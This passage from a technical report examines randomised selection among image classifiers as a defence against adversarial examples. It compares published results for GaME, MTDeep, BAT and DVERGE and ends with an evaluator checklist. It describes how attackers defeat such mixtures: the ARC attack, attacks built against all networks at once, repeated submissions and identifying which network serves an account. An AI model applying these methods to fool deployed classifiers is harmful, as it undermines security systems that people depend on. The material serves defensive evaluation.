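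## Choosing and training networks so that mixing costs little accuracy

The earlier calculations assume a fixed set of networks, but a defender who can choose or train the networks can give up less accuracy for the same security. By the break-even rule, a second network is worth using once α exceeds c ÷ (c + r). The ideal second network is therefore almost as accurate as the best network on clean inputs (small c) and withstands the attack that hurts the best network most (large r). It also has to withstand attacks built against both networks at once, which the rule does not cover.

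### Picking partners with different weaknesses

GaME's CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of partner matters. The most accurate of its seven classifiers is BaRT-1, which applies one random transformation to each image before classifying it. BaRT-1 labels 98.4% of clean images correctly but only 2.5% under the attack designed for it. The next table pairs it with each of the other six, with both classifiers in a pair equally likely to be chosen. Its figures are calculated from the accuracies that Rathbun and colleagues published for single classifiers. The worst case covers all 49 of their attacks, including those on pairs.

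| Partner for BaRT-1 | Partner's clean accuracy | Partner under the attack made for BaRT-1 | Clean accuracy of the equal draw | Worst-case accuracy of the equal draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaRT-5 (five random transformations) | 95.3% | 44.5% | 96.9% | 11.5% |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | 92.4% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 39.5% |
| Spiking network, converted from an ordinary network | 91.5% | 81.5% | 95.0% | 8.5% |
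| Trash is Treasure | 90.1% | 91.0% | 94.3% | 9.0% |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 81.9% | 85.5% | 90.1% | 33.0% |
| Spiking network, trained directly | 81.2% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 8.3% |

BaRT-5 is the closest to BaRT-1 in clean accuracy, but it is a stronger version of the same defence, and the attack made for BaRT-5 cuts BaRT-1's accuracy to 6%. The spiking networks and Trash is Treasure do much better in the third column, where they keep over 80% accuracy, but an attack aimed at BaRT-1 and the partner together cuts the accuracy of the equal draw to below 10% in both cases.

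Only the two adversarially trained networks resist the attack. When the attacker targets BaRT-1 and the vision transformer together, the transformer still labels at least 70% of images correctly. This is probably because fooling an adversarially trained network takes a more specific change to the image, which is hard to combine with the change that fools BaRT-1. Low transfer of single-network attacks is therefore not enough, and at least one network in the mix should also be hard to attack directly. The samples are small, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 9% and 39.5% is too large to be due to chance.

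Choosing between BaRT-1 and the vision transformer with equal probability lowers clean accuracy by 3.0 points compared with using BaRT-1 alone, but raises accuracy under attack by 37 points. This is worthwhile once α exceeds about 7.5%.

Shared architecture is a rough guide to shared weaknesses. In Rathbun and colleagues' separate transfer test, the attack made for the adversarially trained vision transformer left the adversarially trained ResNet with 86.0% accuracy, but it left Trash is Treasure, which also contains a vision transformer, with 21.7%. However, the same attack left the three BaRT classifiers with only 52% to 56%, although they use a different architecture, so the defender still has to measure transfer for each pair.

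Training networks of similar design on separate parts of the data seems to help less. Sengupta and colleagues read Szegedy and colleagues' early MNIST experiments as evidence that splitting the training data does not stop attacks from transferring between networks.

### Why each further network adds less

Roy and colleagues' model gave diminishing returns for attacks that destroy their targets. The same happens with weaker attacks. Suppose every attack leaves its target with accuracy d and every other network with accuracy t. In an equal draw among n networks, the attacker hits the target one time in n, so worst-case accuracy is

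t − (t − d) ÷ n.

As n grows, this approaches t but never exceeds it. Adding networks only reduces the chance of drawing the network the attack targets, while t depends on how well attacks transfer. In MTDeep's ImageNet table, an attack leaves its target with 15.7% accuracy on average and the other networks with 47.7%. With these values, the formula gives 31.7% for two networks, 37.0% for three, 39.7% for four and 42.3% for six.

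The cost on clean inputs doesn't shrink in the same way. If the new network is c points less accurate than the average of those already in use, moving from n networks to n + 1 lowers clean accuracy by c ÷ (n + 1) and raises worst-case accuracy by (t − d) ÷ [n(n + 1)]. The addition pays only when

α > c ÷ [c + (t − d) ÷ n].

When t − d is 32 points and c is 3 points, the threshold rises from 8.6% for the second network to 15.8% for the third and 31.9% for the sixth, so a network that would be a good second choice can be a poor sixth one.

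Real networks are not interchangeable, so a defender would choose the best set of each size and compute its probabilities. The next table gives the results for the printed ImageNet figures with α = 1, where clean accuracy does not affect the choice.

| Networks allowed | Best mix | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VGG-19 | 92.5% | 22.2% |
| 2 | VGG-19 62%, GoogLeNet 38% | 92.8% | 36.7% |
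| 3 | ResNet-152 35%, GoogLeNet 35%, CaffeNet 30% | 91.1% | 40.4% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | VGG-19 40%, GoogLeNet 24%, ResNet-152 19%, CaffeNet 17% | 91.7% | 41.9% |

The second network adds 14.5 points, the third 3.7 and the fourth 1.5. The fifth and sixth add nothing. Correcting the table's swapped labels changes only the last worst-case figure, which becomes about 41%, and the best mix still uses four networks. Sengupta and colleagues saw the same levelling-off and concluded that the field needs networks that share fewer weaknesses.

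The three-network row also shows what happens when the defender ignores clean accuracy. Replacing CaffeNet with VGG-F gives the three-network mix from the trade-off curve, which has 94.0% clean accuracy and 40.1% in the worst case. The mix with CaffeNet is 2.9 points less accurate on clean images and 0.3 points more accurate under attack.

Every candidate network also adds work before deployment. Running one attack for each network and one for each pair takes 28 attacks for seven networks and 55 for ten.

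### Drawing a group of networks

The defender can draw a small group of networks instead of one and combine their answers. GaME either averages the probabilities that the networks give each category and picks the highest, or counts one vote per network. The linear program then assigns a probability to each possible group (seven networks form 127 groups) instead of to each network.

Rathbun and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10. In the rows marked "equal", every permitted group is equally likely.

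| What labels each image | Probabilities | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | Equal | 89.0% | 51.6% |
| One classifier | Computed | 86.0% | 56.4% |
| Average of up to four | Equal | 95.0% | 54.3% |
| Average of up to four | Computed | 93.7% | 62.9% |
| Vote of up to five | Equal | 95.0% | 53.4% |
| Vote of up to five | Computed | 96.2% | 61.2% |

When the system draws a single classifier, computing the probabilities lowers clean accuracy by three points. The computed mix uses the adversarially trained ResNet, whose clean accuracy is only 81.9%, for 36.5% of images, and never uses BaRT-1, the most accurate of the seven. The program does not penalise this loss, because clean accuracy is never its lowest column.

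Voting in groups recovers the accuracy lost by mixing because networks often misclassify different clean images, so the others can outvote the one that is wrong. BaRT-1, BaRT-5 and the adversarially trained ResNet have clean accuracies of 98.4%, 95.3% and 81.9%, so choosing one at random with equal probability gives 91.9%. A majority vote of all three would reach 98.8% if their errors were independent. The true figure is lower because some images are hard for every network, which makes their errors overlap.

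Majority voting can hurt the defender under attack. The attack made for BaRT-5 reduces the accuracy of these three networks to 17.0% (BaRT-5), 6.0% (BaRT-1) and 84.5% (the ResNet). Picking one of them at random with equal probability would then be right 35.8% of the time. A majority vote, again assuming independent errors, would be right only 18.7% of the time, because the two fooled networks outvote the ResNet. The linear program can give such a group little or no probability and favour groups whose members fail under different attacks.

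This helps explain why grouping classifiers improves accuracy on legitimate inputs more than it improves security. Averaging up to four classifiers instead of using one cuts the error rate on clean inputs from 14.0% to 6.3%, but cuts the error rate under the worst attack only from 43.6% to 37.1%.

Compared with using BaRT-1 alone, drawing one classifier with the computed probabilities lowers clean accuracy by 12.4 points and is the better choice only when α exceeds about 19%. The vote of up to five lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and is the better choice once α exceeds about 3.6%. The difference between voting and averaging is less clear. Voting is 2.5 points more accurate than averaging on clean images and 1.7 points less accurate under attack, but the second difference is well within the sampling error of 200 held-out images.

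The paper's text slightly overstates the result. It reports 63% accuracy under attack together with 96.2% clean accuracy, but the first figure comes from averaging up to four classifiers and the second from a vote of up to five. For Tiny ImageNet, it likewise pairs 24.5% accuracy under attack with 72.6% clean accuracy, but the setting that reaches 24.5% has a clean accuracy of only 63.5%. On that dataset, averaging with all group sizes up to four gives 75.8% clean accuracy and 23.7% in the worst case, against 72.0% and 22.4% for one classifier. This gain in clean accuracy is smaller than on CIFAR-10.

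Using a group also requires the defender to run several networks on each input, which matters for slow defences such as Trash is Treasure. The security figures for groups are also less certain than those for a single draw, because the attacks in the table target at most two classifiers and a group can have five. When Rathbun and colleagues attacked three undefended networks at once, combining their outputs raised accuracy from an average of 46.8% to 54.6%, but the attack works poorly on more than two targets.

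### Letting the system refuse an input

GaME's third way of combining answers accepts the category with the most votes, but labels the input as adversarial if the vote is tied. With two networks, any disagreement is a tie, so an attacker has to make both give the same wrong answer, which is much harder than making each of them wrong.

GaME also refuses some legitimate images because its networks disagree on them, which cuts its clean accuracy from 96.2% to 82.9%. Larger groups of networks tie less often, so they refuse fewer legitimate images but also fewer attacks. When every permitted group is equally likely, increasing the maximum group size from two to seven raises clean accuracy from 83.1% to 90.7% but lowers worst-case accuracy from 71.2% to 64.1%.

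Refusal reduces clean accuracy less when the set contains better networks. For a 2025 journal version of GaME, Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues added a much stronger network, a wide ResNet adversarially trained with extra images from a generative model. On CIFAR-10, this network alone has 70% worst-case accuracy, and the published averages imply a clean accuracy of 96.3%. Compared with using it alone, the refusing version of GaME with this network in the set has about 89% clean accuracy (7.2 points lower) and about 88% accuracy under attack (18 points higher), so refusal is worthwhile when α exceeds about 29%. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain under attack is 27 points and the published averages imply a loss of about 8 points on clean images, so the threshold is about 24%.

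These thresholds depend on the assumption that a refusal is no better than a wrong label. But a bank loses far less by sending a refused cheque to a clerk than by misreading it. Suppose that all of the extra 7.2 points on CIFAR-10 are refusals and that each does a fifth as much harm as a wrong label (an invented figure). The refusals are then equivalent to 1.4 points of wrong labels, and the threshold falls to about 7%. In a system that has to answer at once, with no one to check, a refusal may do as much harm as an error or more.

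With the stronger network and no refusals, going from one classifier to votes of up to eight raised worst-case accuracy by only 0.5 points, compared with almost five in the 2022 experiments. This is likely because one network was now so much more robust than the rest that the others had little to correct. But the same change added 9.9 points against an attacker who chose the most effective attack separately for each image.

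### Mixing adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training and random selection can work together, but each reduces the benefit of the other. Before adversarial training, the best mix of MTDeep's three MNIST networks raises worst-case accuracy by 17.5 points over the CNN alone. After adversarial training, the CNN alone reaches 80%, and the best mix of CNN and MLP adds only about four points.

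The smaller gain makes the loss of accuracy for legitimate users harder to justify. Sengupta and colleagues don't report the hardened networks' accuracy on clean images. If the MLP were still 0.8 points less accurate than the CNN, as it was before hardening, the MLP would be worth using once α exceeded 7.4%, up from 3.1%. That threshold also depends on an accuracy measured on 20 images.

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy, and how much depends heavily on the method. Two of GaME's networks used friendly adversarial training, which stops altering a training image soon after the network misclassifies it, so the network sees fewer extreme examples. The vision transformer trained this way has 92.4% clean accuracy, and the ResNet has 81.9%. The ResNet is more robust, with 52.0% accuracy under the strongest attack on it alone, compared with 25.0% for the transformer. The wide ResNet from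 2025 has higher clean accuracy than either and is also more robust. A defender with a weak hardened network may therefore gain more by retraining it than by adjusting how often to draw it.

Mixing helps most when training has protected the networks against one kind of attack but not another. MTDeep later tested ensemble adversarial training, in which each network learns from attacks made for other networks. The networks were trained on the fast gradient attack and then tested against DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary between categories, and projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient steps. These attacks still cut the accuracy of each MNIST network to between 0% and 4%. The computed mix kept about 55% accuracy, compared with about 24% for a mix of networks without this training.

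By the earlier formula, if three networks are drawn equally often and an attack leaves its target with 2% accuracy, the other two must keep about 82% for a worst case of 55%, but only about 35% for a worst case of 24%. Training against the fast gradient attack seems to have made the stronger attacks much more specific to their targets, though it did little to protect those targets. MTDeep's designers could not explain why, so a defender shouldn't assume that the effect will appear with other networks or data.

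### Training networks to differ

Different architectures and ordinary adversarial training reduce transfer only as a side effect. A defender can also train networks explicitly to reduce it. Sengupta and colleagues planned to include differential immunity, their score for how little a set of networks shares its weaknesses, in the training objective. The score ignores clean accuracy, so training on it alone could produce networks that fail differently because some of them are inaccurate. The objective would also need a term that penalises errors on unmodified inputs, with a weight that sets the trade-off between accuracy and differential immunity.

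Another approach, adaptive diversity promoting, avoids some of this conflict. As Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues describe it, training encourages the networks to differ in the categories they rank below their top prediction. The networks can then give a clean image the same correct label while ranking the alternatives differently. An attacker who pushes the image towards one network's second-ranked category may be pushing it towards a category to which another network assigns a low probability.

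Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues get their differences from the input features. Their system, RESSAP, starts from an existing classifier and scores each feature in two ways. Importance is how much accuracy falls when the feature's values are shuffled between examples. Robustness is how little accuracy changes when the feature gets some random noise. The sum of the two is the feature's resilience. RESSAP then

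1. builds feature subsets of increasing size, half of them from the most resilient features, a quarter from the most important and a quarter from the most robust;
2. adds random noise to the training data for each subset;
3. trains one classifier on each subset;
4. draws about a third of the classifiers for each input and adds up their probabilities.

One experiment tested ten classifiers on 600 artificial examples with ten features each, labelled according to their distance from the origin. The attacker could see only the labels the system returned, and searched for the decision boundary by repeated queries. The baseline was a support vector machine.

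| System | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |
| RESSAP without random selection | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| RESSAP without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% |
| Full RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% |

RESSAP has higher clean accuracy and a lower attack success rate than the baseline, but random selection contributes little to either. Removing it leaves clean accuracy unchanged and raises attack success by only 3.1 points. That difference is smaller than the margin of error on each success rate, which is at least five points because half of the examples are malicious and so at most 300 could be attacked. Choosing the features well matters far more for both clean accuracy and security.

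Random selection has a clearer effect on the attacker's effort. Attacks on full RESSAP needed more queries than attacks on the baseline for 78.1% of examples, compared with 65.5% for the version without random selection. A step-by-step search for a boundary goes wrong when the boundary moves between queries. The clean result may depend heavily on the artificial data, and Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested RESSAP on real data or compared it with other robust systems.

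Morphence, a moving target defence, produces a pool of student models from a common source and switches among them at random. *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Scheduler for Morphence* (Annem, 2026) applies it to vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. Annem creates varied students with different amounts of random noise, trains them adversarially, measures their diversity, then computes selection probabilities from a game like MTDeep's. Annem reports that these probabilities make Morphence more robust.

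The diversity check matters because students of one model may inherit its weaknesses and fail together, much as Goodfellow and colleagues' twelve similar networks did.

The comparison with an equal draw is not enough to establish a benefit. A companion project, *Task-Aware Game-Theoretic Scheduling for Morphence-MTD Framework in Time-Series Forecasting* (Mannava, 2026), used computed probabilities to switch between models that predict electricity load and weather. The computed probabilities consistently did better than equal ones, but only about as well as the best single model. If one model is already as good as the mix, the defender can use it for every input and avoid running the others.

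## Testing whether the security gain holds

A defender who mixes networks loses accuracy on legitimate inputs whatever attackers do, but the security gain is known only for attacks that someone has tried. A stronger attack can shrink or remove that gain. An evaluator therefore has to look for the strongest attack on the mixture itself, because the attacks in a payoff table built from single networks can be much weaker.

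### Choosing the attack for each image

A payoff table applies each attack to every image, but an attacker can tailor the change to each image. The mixture's accuracy on one image is the probability of selecting a network that still labels it correctly. A proper test minimises that probability for each image and then averages over the images. The payoff table averages first and then picks the worst attack, so its accuracy figure is never lower and is usually higher.

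In a hypothetical example, a defender picks network A or B at random with equal probability and tests on 100 images. The attack made for A fools A on all 100 images and B on 30. The attack made for B fools B on all 100 and A on a different 30. A table that reports each attack separately would show 35% accuracy for both. An attacker who picks the better of the two attacks for each image fools both networks on 60 images and one network on the other 40, which lowers accuracy to 20%.

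The gap could be much larger for MTDeep's MNIST networks. The attack made for the CNN fools the CNN on 88.4% of images, the MLP on 63.6% and the HRNN on 64.3%, so it could fool all three on up to 63.6%. The attack made for the MLP could fool all three on up to 52.5%. It is therefore possible that, for every image, at least one of the two attacks fools all three networks. An attacker who chose the right attack for each image would then reduce the computed mix's accuracy from 29.2% to 0%. The true figure is probably well above zero, because an image that resists one attack is likely to resist the other. Sengupta and colleagues published only averages, but a defender who has saved every network's label for every altered image can calculate the real figure without building a new attack.

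### Attacking all the networks at once

An attacker can also design a change to an image against the whole set of networks, and this change may be very different from the best attack on any one of them. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) search for such a change by lowering a weighted sum of penalties, one for each network, with the selection probabilities as weights. A network's penalty drops to zero as soon as it mislabels the image, so only the networks that are still right affect the rest of the search. The full method repeats this over several rounds, each time giving more weight to the networks that still labelled the image correctly, and produces a set of changes from which the attacker draws at random.

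They tested it on two sets of five classifiers, using 100 images that all five labelled correctly. One set contained linear classifiers for the digits 0, 1 and 2, each trained with a random three quarters of the pixels blanked out. The other contained standard ImageNet networks. The figures are average accuracies over the five classifiers, which is the expected accuracy when each classifier is equally likely to be drawn.

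| Attack | Linear digit classifiers | ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single classifier | 80% | 70.2% |
| Attack on the averaged output of all five | 31.4% | 26.2% |
| One change per image, built for the equal draw | 12% | 16.2% |

An equal draw would give the 80% if each attack fooled only its own target. Differential immunity, the score Sengupta and colleagues proposed, would then be 1, its maximum. The linear classifiers use largely different pixels, so attacks hardly transfer between them. But a change of the same size, spread over the right pixels, fools most of them at once.

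On ImageNet, running the method for several rounds lowered average accuracy slightly further, to 15.1%. Relying on single-network attacks would have overstated the security of the equal draw, which selects each network with equal probability, by 55 points. Sampling error on 100 images is at most about ten points, far less than this gap. The single change built for the equal draw fooled all five networks on 64 of the 100 images, and no selection probabilities would have helped on those images. None of the five networks was adversarially trained, so a set that includes adversarially trained networks should do better.

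No test of this kind proves that a mixture is secure. Perdomo and Singer show that finding the attacker's best change to an input is NP-hard when the number of classifiers can grow, even if the classifiers are linear. An exact search is feasible for a handful of linear classifiers, but for neural networks any accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy, because a better search could find a more damaging change.

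### Why a common attack gives false comfort

The usual way to attack a mixture is to run a gradient attack on the average error of its networks, weighted by their probabilities. BAT, the two-network defence from 2020, was tested this way. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that the averaged attack can fail even when an easy attack exists.

Suppose that networks A and B each have a score of 1 on an image and misclassify it when the score falls below zero. A's score falls by 1 for each unit of change in one direction, and B's does the same in a direction at right angles to it. The attacker may move the image 1.2 units in total. Moving it 1.2 units in A's direction fools A but not B, so choosing between the networks with equal probability gives the right label half the time. The averaged attack instead moves the image equally in both directions,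 because this produces a higher average logarithmic loss (0.62 compared with 0.56). The image then moves only 0.85 units in each direction, which fools neither network. An evaluator who relied on this attack would record 100% accuracy instead of 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, counts wrong labels instead. It

1. takes the networks in order of selection probability, starting with the one that the defender draws most often;
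2. finds the direction in which that network's nearest boundary lies;
3. adds enough of this direction to the current change to fool the network, then scales the result to the permitted size;
4. runs all the networks on the altered image and keeps the new change unless the mixture's accuracy has gone up.

ARC repeats these steps over many small moves. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers with two categories, if every classifier labels the image correctly and a permitted change can fool at least one of them, ARC finds such a change. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and even for linear classifiers the change ARC finds may not be the most damaging one.

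BAT pairs an adversarially trained main network with a partner trained on attacks made for the main network. When BAT was retested with ARC on four image collections, the pair used the main network for about 90% of images.

| Dataset | Main network alone, standard gradient attack | BAT pair, averaged attack | BAT pair, ARC | Main network alone, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
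| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% | 21.0% |

Under the averaged attack, the pair has an advantage of 11 to 15 points over the main network alone, but this advantage disappears under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag compare the pair under ARC with the main network under the standard attack, and the pair does worse on all four datasets. That comparison is slightly harsh on the pair, because ARC also damages the main network more than the standard attack does. When ARC is used against both, the pair is worse by 0.9 to 1.7 points on three datasets and seems better by three points on SVHN.

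The pair's published accuracy of 52.0% under ARC on SVHN is too high. ARC can fool the main network on 51% of the images and the partner on all of them. An attacker can therefore target the main network on the 51%, where the pair is then right at most 10% of the time, and the partner on the other 49%, where the pair is right at most 90% of the time. The overall accuracy is then at most 49.2%, so even ARC must have missed some changes that work.

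The weak test would also have seemed to justify lower accuracy for legitimate users. On CIFAR-100, the partner is about ten points less accurate than the main network on clean images, so using it 10% of the time lowers clean accuracy by one point. With the apparent gain of 11 points, the pair would pass the break-even rule once α exceeded 8.5%. Under ARC there is no gain, so no value of α justifies the loss. The averaged attack also led to a poor choice of probabilities, the 90/10 split. When Dbouk and Shanbhag measured a CIFAR-10 pair with ARC, always using the main network was best.

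They also retested DVERGE, a method that trains networks to have different weaknesses. Each of three DVERGE networks labelled about 87% of images correctly under the attacks made for the other two, but attacks made for the network itself defeated it completely. In a payoff table with those figures, an equal draw among the three would be about 58% accurate. At the standard size of change for CIFAR-10, the equal draw was 43.4% accurate under the averaged attack and 14.9% accurate under ARC. ARC was also stronger than the averaged attack against networks trained with two other diversity methods, ADP and TRS, and the gap was large for TRS.

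The gain held up better when every network was robust by itself. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained eight networks from different random starts, and each reached about 62% accuracy under attack. Choosing among them with equal probability improved on a single network even under ARC, but by less than three percentage points with all eight. In their 2023 paper, they propose a training method for randomised mixtures and note that other researchers had already shown that earlier heuristics for making networks differ were weak.

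GaME's pair attack also sums gradients from its targets, so the accuracies Rathbun and colleagues measured with it could be too high for the same reason. The attack's adjustable weights may reduce the problem.

### Checking the attack itself

Running a weak attack more times doesn't necessarily reveal that it is weak. On the CIFAR-10 pair, Dbouk and Shanbhag restarted the averaged attack from ten random points, and the measured accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.0%. From these restarts they kept the change with the highest average error, which is the wrong thing to maximise. When the defender drew the main network at least 80% of the time, a much cruder attack on only that network did more damage than the averaged attack.

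Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, offer a check that doesn't rely on gradients. It takes a one- to six-dimensional slice of the space around an image and tries every point on a grid within the permitted distance. If the grid search finds wrong labels where a gradient attack in the same slice finds none, the gradient attack is too weak.

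They tried this on a network with a defence that other researchers had already broken. The grid fooled the network on 95% of the images where any of the searches succeeded, while a gradient attack did so on 63% in one run and 91% in twenty. On an undefended network, the gradient attack reached 92% in one run and 100% in ten.

Lucas and colleagues designed the check for defences without randomness, but it also works for a mixture of known networks. The evaluator can run every network on each grid point and add up the selection probabilities of the networks that classify it correctly. This gives the mixture's exact expected accuracy at that point without any random draws.

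### Repeated attempts

Even a perfect search for the best change understates the danger if the attacker can submit it more than once. If an altered image fools networks with a total selection probability of w, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − w)^k.

With w at 36%, ResNet-152's share of the three-network ImageNet mix, this is 74% for three tries and 89% for five.

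The next table shows the effect on the whole trade-off when the defender chooses between two networks, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, with equal probability. The attacker keeps sending images altered with the attack made for ResNet-152. The table uses MTDeep's reported figures and assumes that GoogLeNet is right on every image that ResNet-152 gets right, which is the best case for the defender. The threshold is the share of images that are attacked above which random selection is better than ResNet-152 alone. Each attacked image counts once, however often the attacker sends it.

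| Tries per image | Accuracy of the equal draw | Gain over ResNet-152 alone (16.0%) | Threshold for α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3% | 19.3 points | 5.4% |
| 2 | 25.6% | 9.6 points | 10.3% |
| 3 | 20.8% | 4.8 points | 18.6% |
| 5 | 17.2% | 1.2 points | 48% |

Legitimate users lose 1.1 points of accuracy in every row. Three tries are enough for an attacker to remove three quarters of the security gained in exchange for that loss.

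If an attacker has unlimited tries, an image stays safe only if every network in use labels it correctly. The mixture's accuracy under a given attack is therefore no higher than that of its weakest member. The three-network mix is at most 6.3% accurate, which is VGG-F's accuracy under the attack made for it. ResNet-152 is 16.0% accurate under its own worst attack, so the mix is less secure against such an attacker than ResNet-152 alone, as well as less accurate on clean images.

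Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. They point out that if the defender had fixed the random choice in advance, the classifier would be equally likely to be right on average, but the attacker would gain nothing by repeating the same image.

They confirmed this with randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. They labelled 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, grouped the copies to simulate repeated votes, and compared the result with a version that reused the same noise every time. The version with fresh noise did worse as the number of tries grew, even with 100 copies per vote.

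Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness adds little even against a single try. They replaced the random noise in three defences with fixed noise and attacked them again. Smoothing was about equally robust with fixed and fresh noise once it used five noisy copies per vote, and the robustness of a defence that refines the image with an energy-based model hardly changed. The accuracy of DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but reached 83% when it alternated between two.

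This argument is weaker for randomised model selection. The three defences still process the image after the noise is fixed, and most of their robustness comes from that processing. Fixing the draw between networks, however, leaves a single network, which an attacker who knows the choice can target directly. A mixture's gain against a single attempt does depend on randomness, so repeated attempts can undo it. How much this matters depends on the setting. Lucas and colleagues assume that queries take little effort and carry no risk, which fits a spam filter better than a bank that investigates each rejected cheque.

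### Fixing the draw

A defender could keep the draw secret but stop it from changing between tries. The method described earlier, which uses a secret key to tie the draw to the input, fails because an attacker can trigger a new draw by changing an unimportant pixel. The formula for repeated tries then applies almost unchanged.

If each account always gets the same network, an attacker can't use one account to get new draws by making small edits to an image. But an attacker who opens five accounts gets five draws, and can also find out which network serves each account. Based on their published accuracies, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet label at least 2.2% of clean images differently, so an attacker with copies of both can choose such an image in advance and tell the networks apart with one query. Once the attacker knows that ResNet-152 serves an account, the network's accuracy under attack is 16.0%,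 the same as without the mixture.

A fixed draw for each user leaves average accuracy on legitimate inputs unchanged, but it gives some users the weakest network every time. In the three-network mix, 29% of users would always get VGG-F, which is 2.6 points less accurate than ResNet-152. Limiting the number of attempts, or sending near-duplicates of a rejected input to a person, avoids this problem, although an attacker with many accounts can spread attempts across them.

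### Copied networks and new networks

A later MTDeep experiment tested attacks built on a copied network instead of the originals. The mixture kept about 32% accuracy, compared with about 24% under direct attack, so hiding the networks raised accuracy by about eight points in that test.

The 32% isn't a worst case. A copy trained on more answers might be closer to the original, and an attacker who submits each image several times can see where the networks disagree and try to copy them separately. Sengupta and colleagues also mention attacks that search by querying a system directly, without a copy. A test with one copied network covers none of these and doesn't measure what happens when the attacker resubmits a failed image.

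Song, Yan and Tan (2019) argue in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* that a system drawing from three to six known networks is safe only because the attacker doesn't know which one will answer. With so few networks, they object, an attacker may find one change that fools them all. Perdomo and Singer's result of 64 images out of 100 supports this objection, at least for networks without adversarial training.

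Song and colleagues propose that each device, such as a car that reads road signs, should make its own networks after it leaves the factory. When the car is idle, its computer adds random changes to the weights of the factory network and retrains it, which is up to four times faster than training from scratch. The car uses a new network only if it reaches the manufacturer's required accuracy on validation images. At run time, several of these networks label each image, and the system uses the majority label. It treats strong disagreement as a sign of attack and can then ask the driver.

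Attacks built against the factory network still fooled a new network 7% to 17% of the time. This is much lower than most transfer rates in MTDeep's tables, but these attacks used only the factory network. An attacker who knows how the new networks are trained could train a batch of practice networks and find an input change that fools most of them, which would be a harder test of the defence. Song and colleagues leave out attackers who extract the new networks from the car, arguing that anyone with physical access could do worse things.

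The approach also makes clean accuracy harder to guarantee. Each car has different networks, so an accuracy measured at the factory doesn't apply exactly to any one car.

### A checklist for evaluators

1. **State the threat.** Write down the largest permitted change, what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets per image.
2. **Attack each network alone.** Save every network's label for every altered image, and pick the most damaging attack separately for each image. The resulting average is an upper limit on the mixture's accuracy under attack.
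3. **Attack the whole mixture.** Use the real selection probabilities and at least one attack that counts wrong labels, such as ARC. If the result is above the limit from step 2, the attack is too weak.
4. **Push the attacks harder.** Add steps and random restarts until accuracy stops falling. Enlarge the permitted change and check that accuracy heads towards zero. Search a few slices around some images with a grid.
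5. **Test the best single network in the same way.** Use the same images and attacks, so that the mixture doesn't look better or worse because of a different test.
6. **Recompute the probabilities.** Add the new attacks to the payoff table, solve the program again and attack the new mixture. Continue until the worst-case accuracy settles.
7. **Allow for repetition.** Work out accuracy after one, three and five tries, and the share of attacked images that every network in use labels correctly.
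8. **Give intervals.** Use images that played no part in choosing the probabilities. With 1,000 images, the 95% margin is up to 3.1 points, too wide to confirm a gain of two or three.
9. **Measure clean accuracy on the deployed system.** Send it fresh labelled inputs, let it make its own draws, and run the best single network on the same inputs. For the equal draw between ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, 10,000 images would measure the 1.1-point loss to within about half a point. Check the log of draws as well. Over 10,000 inputs, a network with a 36% probability should answer between about 35% and 37% of them, and a larger difference suggests a fault in the random selection.

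## Comparing random selection with one robust network or a vote

A defender can also resist attacks with a single adversarially trained network, or with a fixed rule that combines several networks. Both always give the same answer to the same input, so an attacker can't succeed by resubmitting an input that failed, and legitimate users don't get inconsistent answers. A random draw is worth using only if no fixed classifier within the defender's resources matches it on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

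### Two classifiers that fail alone and work together

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which a random draw between two classifiers beats either one alone. Half of all inputs are labelled blue and lie at 0 on a line. The other half are labelled red and split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1.

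Classifier L labels inputs to the left of −½ red and all others blue. Classifier R labels inputs to the right of +½ red and all others blue. Each has 75% accuracy on clean inputs but mislabels every input under attack. Against L, for example, the attacker moves the blue inputs to −1 and the red inputs at −1 to 0, and L already mislabels the red inputs at +1.

Now suppose that the defender draws L and R equally often. The attacker can still move every red input to 0, where both classifiers answer blue. But a blue input has to go left to fool L and right to fool R, so the attack on it works only half the time. Blue inputs make up half of the total, which gives 25% accuracy under attack. (In the usual terminology, the adversarial risk is 3/4 and the standard risk is still 1/4.)

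The last two rows of this table add two other fixed classifiers, calculated from the same set-up.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| L or R alone | 75% | 0% |
| Equal draw between L and R | 75% | 25% |
| Red on both sides, blue in the middle | 100% | 0% |
| Always blue | 50% | 50% |

No fixed classifier matches the random draw on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. To reach 75% clean accuracy, a fixed classifier must label the point 0 blue and at least one of the outer points red. The attacker can then move all the blue inputs to that red point and all the red inputs to 0, which reduces its accuracy to 0%. A defender who must keep 75% clean accuracy therefore gains from the draw.

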